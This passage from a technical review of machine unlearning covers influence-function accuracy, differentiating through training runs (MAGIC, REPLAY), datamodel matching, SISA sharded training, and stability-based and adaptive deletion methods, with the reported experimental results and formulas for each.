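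The linear approximation can introduce an error as large as the influence itself, for both strong and weak influences. The two groups still stay far apart, so TRAK can distinguish them even though the individual values are wrong and the exact ranking can change. The leave-one-out shortcut adds very little error. Compression causes more trouble because it multiplies the large influence by $k/d$ but the small one by $\sqrt{k/d}$, which reduces the contrast between them from $B$ to about $B\sqrt{k/d}$. If $B$ is 100 and the method keeps one number for every 10,000 weights, the contrast disappears.

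Tong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated classifier with 200 weights. They divided the 5th percentile of examples' influences on themselves by the 95th percentile of their influences on unrelated examples. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after the linear approximation. It fell to 1.11 when TRAK compressed the gradients to half their size, and to 0.42 when it compressed them to a tenth.

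The main theorems require fewer weights than training examples and a well-behaved Hessian near the solution, conditions that many large networks do not meet. Experiments on CIFAR-10 images gave qualitatively similar results, which is some evidence that the explanation applies more widely.

### Do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned?

Retraining a language model without each example in turn is infeasible. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead removed every training sentence with a chosen property and checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each property, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that had it. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered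 model got wrong, so the removed sentences had plausibly made the difference.

Four of the properties were grammatical. One was the use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". Another was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. Filtering reduced the largest model's accuracy on these words from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other tests concerned facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital.

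Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by each sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. They tried three approximations: K-FAC; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients; and a comparison of gradients that ignores curvature. The table gives the highest share of the top ten sentences that had the target property.

| Property | Best share of the top ten |
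|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar sentences | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while the plain comparison was consistently the weakest. For reflexive pronouns, BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula from search engines, found the right sentences every time and outperformed every influence method. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions but did worse on the other properties. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, the influence ranking depended on having the incorrect sentence for comparison, which someone investigating an ordinary model output may not have.

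Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy", although it has no reflexive pronoun. The results for facts were less encouraging. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Sentence length was another confounding factor, as 22% of the sentences had no finite verb and some were little more than a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues think that scaling all gradients to the same length gave these very short sentences too much weight.

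The experiment used relatively small models and one random seed for each setting, and automatic filters can miss relevant sentences. It also tested whether highly ranked sentences had the right property, but did not involve retraining to see whether those particular sentences mattered most. Sindlinger and colleagues cite broadly similar results from Ruis and colleagues for models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

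### What could an unlearner do with a correct ranking?

A correct influence ranking would help a developer choose a forget set. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a digit dataset, then ranked all the images by their estimated influence on their own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled images. A developer could search for poisoned data or the source of an unwanted behaviour in the same way. When people withdraw their own records, the forget set is already known, so no ranking is needed to choose it.

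To carry out the deletion, a developer also needs to know how far and in which direction to move each weight. Suppose that deleting three examples one at a time would change a test loss by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Estimates of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same ranking, but they are ten times too small and concern only one prediction. The LDS only checks order, so it does not measure errors in scale like this one. Certified unlearning needs a proven limit on the remaining error, which even a very high rank correlation does not provide.

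Rankings of single examples can also mislead when the forget set has several members. If a dataset contains two copies of an unusual photograph, deleting either one may change almost nothing, because the network still learns the same thing from the other. Even a perfect leave-one-out ranking would put both near the bottom, although deleting them together could have a large effect.

Finding the right examples also doesn't guarantee that removing them will remove what the model has learned. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on openly licensed text had learned about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in its training data. After they filtered out the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, the retrained model lost 52 of these facts and kept the rest. Some of the surviving facts may have come from sentences the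 filter missed, and others from indirect evidence. Retraining still removed the filtered sentences exactly, and it would have done so even if a perfect ranking had put them all last.

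## Can influence be traced by differentiating through the training run?

A developer can differentiate the whole training run instead of estimating influence from the finished weights. The developer fixes the starting weights, the batch order and every other source of randomness, then multiplies the loss of each training example $i$ by a number $p_i$ whenever it appears in a batch. Setting every $p_i$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting $p_i$ to 0 leaves example $i$ out.

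Any output of the trained network, such as its loss on a test image, is now a deterministic function $f(p)$. Its derivatives at $p = 1$ predict what deleting a set $S$ would do:

$$f(\text{without } S) \approx f(1) - \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}.$$

Differentiating through the training run needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. For plain SGD, the derivative comes from the same matrix product that Hara and colleagues derived. The prediction is for a repeat of one particular run, using the same batches minus the deleted examples.

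### Working backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom call their method MAGIC. Let $s_t$ be the optimizer's state before step $t$, which includes the network's weights and, for AdamW, its running averages of past gradients. Each step computes $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, p)$, and training ends at $s_T$. MAGIC starts from the end:

1. Compute $\Delta_T = \partial f/\partial s_T$, the effect of a small change in the final state on the output.
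2. Load the state and the batch for the last step.
3. Compute $\Delta_{t+1}\,\partial h_t/\partial p$, which is the contribution of each example in that batch, and add it to a running total.
4. Compute $\Delta_t = \Delta_{t+1}\,\partial h_t/\partial s_t$, the effect of a small change in the state one step earlier.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the previous training step, until the start of training.

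As an illustration, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. The learning rate is 0.5, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and a target. Example A, with target 2, moves the weight to 1. Example B, with target 4, then moves it to 2.5. If the output of interest is the final weight, $\Delta_2 = 1$. B moved the weight by 1.5, so the derivative for B is $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$. B's step halves any earlier change in the weight, so $\Delta_1 = 0.5$. A moved the weight by 1, so the derivative for A is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

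Retraining without A gives 2, and retraining without B gives 1, exactly as the derivatives predict. Retraining without both examples leaves the weight at 0, a fall of 2.5, but the two predicted falls add up to only 2. The sum misses the interaction between the examples, because B's effect on the weight depends on the value A left it at.

### Recomputing the old states

Working backwards requires the states in reverse order. Standard software for automatic differentiation would store every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Saving only the state at each step takes less space, but still too much for a large model. For a model with a billion weights, trained with AdamW in 32-bit numbers, one state takes about 12 gigabytes, so 10,000 steps would take about 120 terabytes.

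*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that reduces the storage by saving a few checkpoints and retraining from them to recover the states in between. For a run of 1,000 steps, it might save every hundredth state. To work back through the last hundred steps, it reruns training from step 900 and saves every tenth state. It then reruns the last ten steps, saves every state, differentiates through those steps and deletes the saved states before moving on to the previous ten.

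If REPLAY divides each stretch into $k$ parts, it stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes about $T\log_k T$ extra training steps. With $k = 10$, the 10,000-step run needs about 40 stored states, or 480 gigabytes, and about 40,000 extra steps. Training must be deterministic so that the replayed states match the originals. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, attributing one test output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

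### Why training has to be smooth

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, the derivatives were often infinite and generally of little use, because the function they were differentiating was too jagged. If lowering $p_i$ by 0.01 changes an output by 0.001, lowering it by 0.02 should change the output by roughly 0.002. In a jagged function, the second change could be almost anything. The one-weight model with a ridge is an extreme case, because its trained weight jumps by about 2 when the ridge passes the starting point, and the derivative on either side can't be used to predict the jump.

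To measure smoothness, they train three networks: one on the original data, one on slightly altered data, and one on data altered twice as much in the same direction. Call their weights $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_j |\theta_{2,j}-\theta_{0,j}|\;\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{1,j}-\theta_{0,j})\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta_{2,j}-\theta_{1,j})}{\sum_j |\theta_{2,j}-\theta_{0,j}|},$$

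which is 1 if every weight keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if every weight that ends up displaced has reversed. Standard configurations of ResNet-9 were not smooth. Wider layers, smaller final outputs, and normalisation before the non-linear units instead of after them all helped, at a small cost in accuracy.

For Adam-family optimizers, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root that the optimizer divides each update by. They also found that a few hundred initial training steps are enough to make the rest of the run smooth, and they leave those steps out of the differentiation. The derivatives therefore omit the effect of every example in those steps. This is a serious gap for unlearning, because Kwok and colleagues found that small changes matter most at the start of training.

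### Accurate predictions for short runs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same seed, and comparing the retrained models' outputs with MAGIC's predictions. When they deleted 1% of CIFAR-10, the LDS for ResNet-9 was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, the LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost correctly, whereas estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

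The comparison puts the earlier methods at some disadvantage, because they are designed to predict the average over many seeds and the test used only one. The Gemma experiment also covered only fine-tuning, which changed a small set of added weights and left the pretrained ones fixed, so its scores do not measure the influence of the pretraining data.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each deletion size. Over ten seeds, the average LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 when they deleted 1% of the images and 0.78 when they deleted 5%. This decline is expected for a linear prediction. In four fine-tuning runs of a 92-million-weight language model on short stories, however, the LDS was above 0.99 for both deletion sizes.

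### What goes wrong in long runs

The ResNet-9 run in the original MAGIC experiment lasted only 600 steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the method on language models trained from scratch for much longer. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic problems. They studied how the training data influenced the models' losses on problems that combined addition and multiplication in an order missing from that data.

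Training a model with 86 million weights took 30,518 steps. The derivative $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through the run. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the whole run, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is only about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores for individual passages were infinite or undefined. The largest finite score, $5.5\times10^{30}$, is useless as a prediction because no single passage could change the loss by nearly that much.

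Lee and colleagues then limited the size of $\Delta_t$ at each step, which made every score finite. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, but with only twelve retrained subsets per seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance. Limiting $\Delta_t$ also means the scores are no longer true derivatives, which may explain some of the failure. Using a larger constant inside the optimizer's square root didn't solve the problem either. At the two larger values they tried, the model learned no arithmetic, so there was nothing to attribute.

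The method worked much better over short stretches. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, continued training for 100 steps from each, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 for one stretch and 0.99 for the other three. Comparing gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 or less, so following the training path helped even over 100 steps.

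With the smaller model and 256 passages per batch, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for 100-step runs, but fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400. Run length cannot be the only factor, since MAGIC had succeeded on the 600-step image run. That run used large batches and a network modified to be smooth, and Lee and colleagues also got better results with larger batches.

The scores also depended heavily on the run. Lee and colleagues scored the same passages in different runs of the 86-million-weight model. Changing the batch size, the optimizer or the damping gave rank correlations between runs of −0.01 to 0.09, and changing the seed gave 0.00 to 0.08. Averaging over seeds would help, but if two runs' scores have a correlation of 0.05, two averages would each need roughly 170 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with each other.

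The contribution of a whole type of data can be clear even when the contribution of one passage changes from run to run. Worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training from a checkpoint, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they removed the same number of random passages.

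### Where trajectory estimates lose accuracy

Deng and colleagues examined a related method that follows the training path but replaces each step's Hessian with an approximation built from gradients. They left one example out of a single training step, retrained from there, and compared the result with the estimate. All the models were trained with AdamW, but the usual formula assumes plain SGD. The table gives the rank correlation for that formula and for their AdamW version at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

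| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

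Using the correct optimizer improved the estimates everywhere, but at high learning rates they remained poor for three of the four models. Most of the remaining error in the dense network came from treating the deletion's effect as linear. A higher learning rate increases this error at each step, and the errors accumulate until training ends. For examples removed near the end of training, the estimates ranked the effects within a batch almost perfectly.

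Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which calculates the derivative exactly. But its prediction is also linear, so the same kind of error probably contributed to Lee and colleagues' results. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that indicates which examples have the largest errors without retraining. Its rank correlation with the true errors was 0.83 to 0.89, but it does not give an upper limit on any of them, which a certificate would need.

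### Tracing many outputs at once

MAGIC needs a separate replay for every output, so tracing 500 test images takes 500 replays. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by measuring several outputs together. The backward pass normally starts from the gradient of one output. Because differentiation is linear, starting from a mixture, such as twice the first output's gradient minus the second's, gives the same mixture of the two outputs' influence scores. Chen and colleagues measure a limited number of mixtures and estimate each output's scores by combining the results. Each replay requires one additional pass forwards through training.

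They offer two ways of choosing the mixtures, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to minimize the squared error in reconstructing the whole table of scores, and SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. These goals differ because a few outputs with very large scores dominate the squared error, whereas the LDS counts every output equally. With 100 replays for 500 CIFAR-10 images, MAGE had a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34.

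| Replays for 500 outputs, 1% of data deleted | CIFAR-10 LDS | Short stories LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 50, chosen by SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, chosen by SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, full MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than random mixtures in all these cases, but using a fifth as many replays cut the LDS by about half.

### From predicted outputs to an unlearned model

If the forget set is already known, MAGIC takes more computation than retraining. One replay takes as much computation as three to five training runs and predicts only one output. Retraining takes about one run and produces the new weights, which can be used to compute every output. MAGIC is more useful for comparing many possible deletions, because one replay gives the influence of every training example on the chosen output.

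A correct prediction also leaves the model as it was. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe a system that keeps the original weights $\hat w$ and corrects each answer. If $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated influence of training example $i$ on the output for input $x$, the corrected output is

$$h(x) = f(\hat w, x) - \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x).$$

Anyone who obtains the weights can skip the correction. The system would also have to estimate influence again for each new input, which would slow it down.

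Georgiev and colleagues therefore fine-tune the original network to match the corrected outputs. They call this method *datamodel matching*, because a datamodel predicts a network's outputs from its training data. They compute $h(x)$ for every example in the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, then train the network to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and these targets.

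Many other approximate methods raise the loss on the forget set without an estimate of what it would be after retraining. That level varies by example, and some examples would still have a low loss because similar ones remain in the data. A method that keeps raising the loss will eventually push it above that level on some examples. Datamodel matching avoids this by giving each example its own target.

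The earlier linear model that fitted two examples exactly shows why the targets help. Further training on the retained example left the weights at $(1,1)$, whereas retraining gave $(1,0)$. The retrained model outputs 1 for both the retained input $(1,0)$ and the deleted input $(1,1)$. Matching these outputs requires $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, so fine-tuning on them leads to the retrained weights, $(1,0)$. But if the predicted target for the deleted input were 1.1, fine-tuning would end at $(1, 0.1)$. In a non-linear network, many different weights can produce the same outputs on a finite set of inputs, so fine-tuning may not reach the retrained weights even with perfect targets.

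Georgiev and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a larger image collection. They first fine-tuned with the true outputs of retrained networks as targets. This matched the retrained networks closely with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Predicted targets worked nearly as well, although some outputs on the retain set still differed noticeably.

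These percentages exclude the computation needed to make the predictions. For CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues estimated the influences by training between 1,000 and 40,000 networks on random subsets of the data. They treat this as a one-time step that can serve many deletion requests, although they tested only single requests and note that the estimates may need updating after many changes to the model. Estimates from TRAK took a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, but still outperformed earlier unlearning methods.

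MAGIC could supply more accurate targets for one particular model, but it would need a lot of compute. Fine-tuning needed a sample of retained images equal to at least about 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 2,000 images. With one replay per image, computing the targets would take the equivalent of 6,000 to 10,000 training runs. The derivatives could be reused for later forget sets, at least while the model stayed close to the original.

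The method has no guarantee for neural networks. Georgiev and colleagues' proofs concern linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and they assume that the targets are the true outputs of the retrained model. If $X$ contains the inputs of all the training examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w^*$ is the retrained solution, then after $t$ steps on the full dataset

$$w_t - w^* = (I - 2\eta X^\top X)^t\,(\hat w - w^*).$$

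The error shrinks exponentially if the learning rate is small enough. When each step uses randomly chosen data, training to match the targets still converges exponentially, but with continued training on the retain set, the expected squared error shrinks no faster than $1/t^2$.

For networks, they rely on a test that compares the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models, one image at a time. Close agreement shows that the two groups usually treat those images alike, but the test doesn't give values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ or examine the weights. Guo and colleagues could mask the error left by a Newton step because they had proved how large it could be. No such limit is known for the error left by datamodel matching, so a developer cannot tell how much noise would hide it.

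## What does exact unlearning cost for convolutional and other deep networks?

A developer doesn't need to trace an example's influence through a network if training has confined that influence to a small part of the model. Bourtoule and colleagues based SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training on this idea. It works for any kind of model, and its exactness doesn't depend on the shape of the loss.

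### Confining each example to one sub-model

SISA training has four steps:

1. Divide the training examples at random into $S$ *shards*, so that each example belongs to only one.
2. Divide each shard into $R$ *slices*.
3. Train a separate sub-model on each shard. Start with the first slice and save a checkpoint, then add the second slice, train on both and save again, and continue until the sub-model has trained on the whole shard.
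4. To classify a new input, let every sub-model vote and return the most popular label.

The sub-models never exchange gradients or weights, so an example can affect only the sub-model for its own shard. Suppose someone asks to delete an example from the seventh slice of shard 3. The developer loads the checkpoint of sub-model 3 saved after the sixth slice, then repeats the rest of its training without the example. The other sub-models stay as they are. Even if the example sent sub-model 3 to a different minimum, retraining removes that effect because it starts from a point before the example first appeared.

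The voting rule must not be trained on the training data, or the developer would have to unlearn data from it too. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to weight the sub-models' votes, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify this.

The unlearned ensemble has the same distribution as one that SISA trains from scratch on the retain set. This is strictly true only if the developer assigns each example to a shard independently of the others. If the shards must be equal in size, deletions can leave an arrangement that a fresh division would never produce. For example, if the developer splits four examples evenly between two shards and then deletes both examples in one shard, the other shard still holds two, whereas a fresh division would put one in each.

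The ensemble does not have the same distribution as a single network trained on the whole retain set. A developer therefore has to choose SISA before training starts, and *To forget is to preserve* (2026) notes that adding it to an existing model isn't practical. The method also suits separate images or records better than graphs, where sharding cuts the links between items. Some modular language models similarly confine documents to separate parts of the model.

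### How much retraining remains?

With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining on at most about 5% of the data. If the developer collects $K$ random deletions and handles them together, each shard escapes all of them with probability $(1-1/S)^K$. The expected number of sub-models to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right).$$

With 20 shards, 8 deletions require retraining 6.7 sub-models on average, or about a third of the data. Sixty deletions require retraining 19.1, so SISA saves almost no computation. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA was faster than full retraining only with fewer than about three deletions per shard.

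The saving is larger if each deletion must be handled immediately. Retraining a sub-model after each of eight requests takes about 40% as much computation in total as training on the whole dataset once, while the alternative is eight full retrainings.

Slices save less than shards do. Suppose a shard has $D$ examples and ordinary training would go through them $e'$ times. For one random deletion, the expected number of examples to process, counting repeats, is

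$$e'D\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}\right).$$

Without slices it would be $e'D$, so even an unlimited number of slices makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. The later stages of training take longest because they cover the most slices, and every deletion requires repeating the last stage. In the best case, when the deleted example is in the last of 50 slices, retraining is 25.5 times as fast.

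These figures assume that training with slices processes as many examples in total as training without them. Since the early stages cover only part of the shard, the developer must multiply the number of epochs by $2R/(R+1)$, which is nearly two for 50 slices. The best training settings may also change, and searching for them takes more computation.

The developer also has to store $S \times R$ checkpoints. With 20 shards and 50 slices, that is 1,000 copies of the weights, or about 100 gigabytes for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with about 25 million weights. Bourtoule and colleagues did not measure storage, but they quoted cloud prices of 2.3 to 5.8 cents per gigabyte per month, compared with at least 25 cents per hour for a GPU. At those storage prices, the checkpoints would cost between 2 and 6 dollars a month.

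### Speed and accuracy in practice

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices on shopping records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet. They deleted about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. The speed-ups compare the number of examples SISA must process with the number needed to retrain a single network once. Separate tests on Purchase and SVHN confirmed that training time was proportional to the number of examples processed.

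| Dataset | Deletions | Sub-models expected to need retraining | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 |

The number of deletions explains most of the decline in speed-up from Purchase to ImageNet. Deleting the same percentage of a larger dataset removes more examples, and these fall into more of the 20 shards. Combining the calculations for shards and slices, using only the number of deletions from each dataset, gives expected speed-ups of about 4.2, 2.2 and 1.4.

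Using more shards would restore the speed-up but lower accuracy, because each sub-model would have less data. On the simpler datasets, 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but larger numbers of shards lowered it by more than 5. On ImageNet, 20 shards left each sub-model with about 64 images per class. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points in the test with 39 deletions.

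Changing how the sub-models' predictions were combined recovered some of the lost accuracy. When the sub-models voted on ImageNet images, top-5 accuracy was on average 16.14 points below a single network's 92.87%. Averaging their predicted probabilities instead reduced the gap to 11.77 points.

Transfer learning helped more. Bourtoule and colleagues started all the sub-models from a network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained them on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. With 10 shards, accuracy was about 4 points below that of a single network trained the same way, and top-5 accuracy was less than 1 point below.

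Without pretraining, accuracy on CIFAR-100 can drop severely. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, trained 10 sub-models from random weights, each an 18-layer ResNet-18 trained on about 50 images per class. The ensemble was only about 21% accurate, whereas a single ResNet-18 usually exceeds 70%.

Starting every sub-model from weights pretrained on ImageNet works only if nobody asks to delete an ImageNet picture, because those weights depend on every picture in the dataset.

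### Grouping examples that people may delete together

A developer who can predict which data will be deleted can concentrate it in a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries. A tenth of the data came from one country, whose users were ten times as likely to request deletion as those in the largest country. Grouping users by how likely they were to request deletion reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on SVHN was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

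Deleting a whole class is an extreme case, because random sharding spreads its examples over every shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of SISA for this purpose. S K and colleagues' method, IDSISA, instead uses influence functions to group examples. It trains a network on all the data for three epochs, estimates each example's influence, and tries to place similar, highly influential examples in the same shard. When IDSISA retrains a sub-model, it also uses distillation, which trains the sub-model to imitate those that the deletion did not affect. Distillation is meant to recover some of the accuracy lost by training sub-models in isolation.

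In their main test, S K and colleagues deleted all 5,000 training images of cats from CIFAR-10. The deletion took 81.2 minutes with IDSISA and 86.7 with ordinary SISA. But the initial training of all ten SISA sub-models had taken only 59.9 minutes, so on these figures starting again would have been faster. IDSISA's reported speed-up over retraining a single network is also inconsistent, at 5.9 to 7.4 in one table and 1.39 in another.

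After the deletion in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ensemble still classified 12.3% of cat images correctly with IDSISA and 18.6% with SISA. A network trained without any examples labelled "cat" learns never to predict "cat", so its score should be close to zero. Both methods did score zero on the deleted classes in the CIFAR-100 experiment. This is another reason to treat the CIFAR-10 results as weak evidence about the cost of exact removal.

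IDSISA's guarantee is also weaker than exact unlearning. It requires only that the deleted examples play no part in the computation that produces the new weights, and S K and colleagues acknowledge that distillation changes the distribution of the result. Distillation also links sub-models. If sub-model 1 has imitated sub-model 2, a later deletion from shard 2 requires retraining both, and in the worst case a chain of links includes every shard. The assignment of examples to shards also depends on a network trained on all the data, including examples that are later deleted. Retraining from scratch without those examples would produce new influence scores and possibly different shards.

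### When can the developer keep the old model?

SISA reduces how much retraining a deletion requires, while the method in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) reduces how often a deletion requires any retraining.

Suppose training produces model A 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time, but would produce each half the time without a certain example. To delete the example, a developer who has B keeps B, and a developer who has A switches to B with probability one sixth. Each model then has a 50% probability, so the deletion is exact, although the developer changes the model in only 10% of cases.

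This 10% is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of models. If adding or deleting one example never changes the distribution by more than $\rho$, then in principle at most a fraction $\rho$ of deletions need a new model. Nobody can write down the distribution over a real network's final weights, so Ullah and colleagues work with the record of the training run.

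Their simpler algorithm is ordinary SGD with a record of every batch. If the deleted example was never in a batch, the recorded batches have the same distribution as random batches from the retain set, and the developer keeps the model. Otherwise, the developer resumes training from the step where the example first appeared, using new batches. The method is exact for any loss but saves little for a deep network. In a run of 50 epochs, an example first appears after about one epoch on average, so the developer repeats about 98% of the training.

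The other algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every gradient, so that many steps could plausibly have come from either dataset. For each batch that contained the deleted example, the developer replaces it with another example and computes the new average gradient $g'$. Let $g$ be the old average and $\xi$ the noisy gradient that training actually used. The developer keeps the step with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\phi(\xi;\,g',\sigma^2)}{\phi(\xi;\,g,\sigma^2)}\right),$$

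where $\phi$ is the Gaussian density with the given mean and variance. If every step passes, the model stays the same. At the first failure, the developer replaces $\xi$ with its mirror image about the midpoint between $g$ and $g'$, and retrains from there. The check takes little computation because it concerns only the batches that contained the example.

The noise has to be large compared with the change in the gradient. If a deletion changes a one-dimensional gradient from 1.0 to 1.1, a step fails about 4% of the time with a noise standard deviation of 1, and 38% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a 4% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 such steps is 98%. Longer training therefore needs more noise, which lowers accuracy.

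*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes Ullah and colleagues' approach as a method for convex problems, and so does a follow-up to their work, *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023). This is only partly right. The proof of exactness applies to any loss that is an average over examples, including that of a neural network. The bound on how often retraining occurs requires gradients of limited length, which a developer can enforce by shortening long ones. Only the accuracy theorem needs a smooth convex loss. It guarantees that if a fraction $\rho$ of requests lead to retraining, the training loss exceeds its minimum by at most about $1/\sqrt{\rho n}$, up to constants. With a million examples and retraining for 1% of requests, this is about 0.01. (SISA has no such guarantee, even in simple settings, as the follow-up points out.)

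Their only experiment trained logistic regression on 60,000 handwritten digits for 200 steps of 50 images each, or a sixth of an epoch. Deep networks usually train for many epochs, so the experiment gives little indication of how much noise they would need or how accurate they would be.

### Requests that depend on the published model

SISA's guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the random assignment of data to shards. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. Their requests then depend on the model, and therefore on the shard assignment used to train it.

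Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee fails completely. A dataset contains two copies of every example, and SISA divides it at random into three shards. Each sub-model is a lookup table that gives the correct label for examples in its shard and a dummy answer for all others. The majority vote is correct when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If people then delete exactly the examples that the ensemble classifies correctly, the only pairs left are those with both copies in the same shard, and the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would divide the remaining data at random again, and the new ensemble would classify about two thirds of it correctly.

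An outsider can choose these deletions using only the ensemble's outputs. Each deletion follows the SISA procedure correctly, but the remaining examples are no longer randomly arranged.

Gupta and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets, with two or six shards and every sub-model public. Networks tend to be overconfident about their own training images, so the attacker guessed that each image had been used to train the sub-model most confident in its correct label. The attacker then deleted all the images that seemed to be in the first half of the shards. After full retraining, the sub-models from that half would be less accurate than the others in about half of the trials. With SISA, the frequency clearly differed from this on all three datasets.

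Gupta and colleagues fix this by limiting what the published answers reveal about the shards. The developer keeps the sub-models private, assigns examples to each shard independently, and adds randomness to the vote so that the answers are differentially private. Here, differential privacy protects the random choices made in training, not the training data. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, an unlearning method that works for requests fixed in advance also works for adaptive requests, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. The resulting unlearning is certified but no longer exact.

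Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the developer must retrain everything when the budget runs out. If the total budget is $\varepsilon$ and each answer uses $\varepsilon'$, the number of answers allowed is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this is only 22. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, adding modest noise to the gradients during training defeated their attack with a small loss of accuracy, though a different attack might still succeed.

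Deterministic methods avoid the problem, as do methods that use only new randomness drawn after each request. A developer could make sharded training deterministic by fixing all the random seeds and assigning each example to a shard by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. Retraining would then have only one possible outcome, whatever the reason for the request. Ullah and colleagues' algorithms are not protected in general, because they reuse random choices from the original training run.

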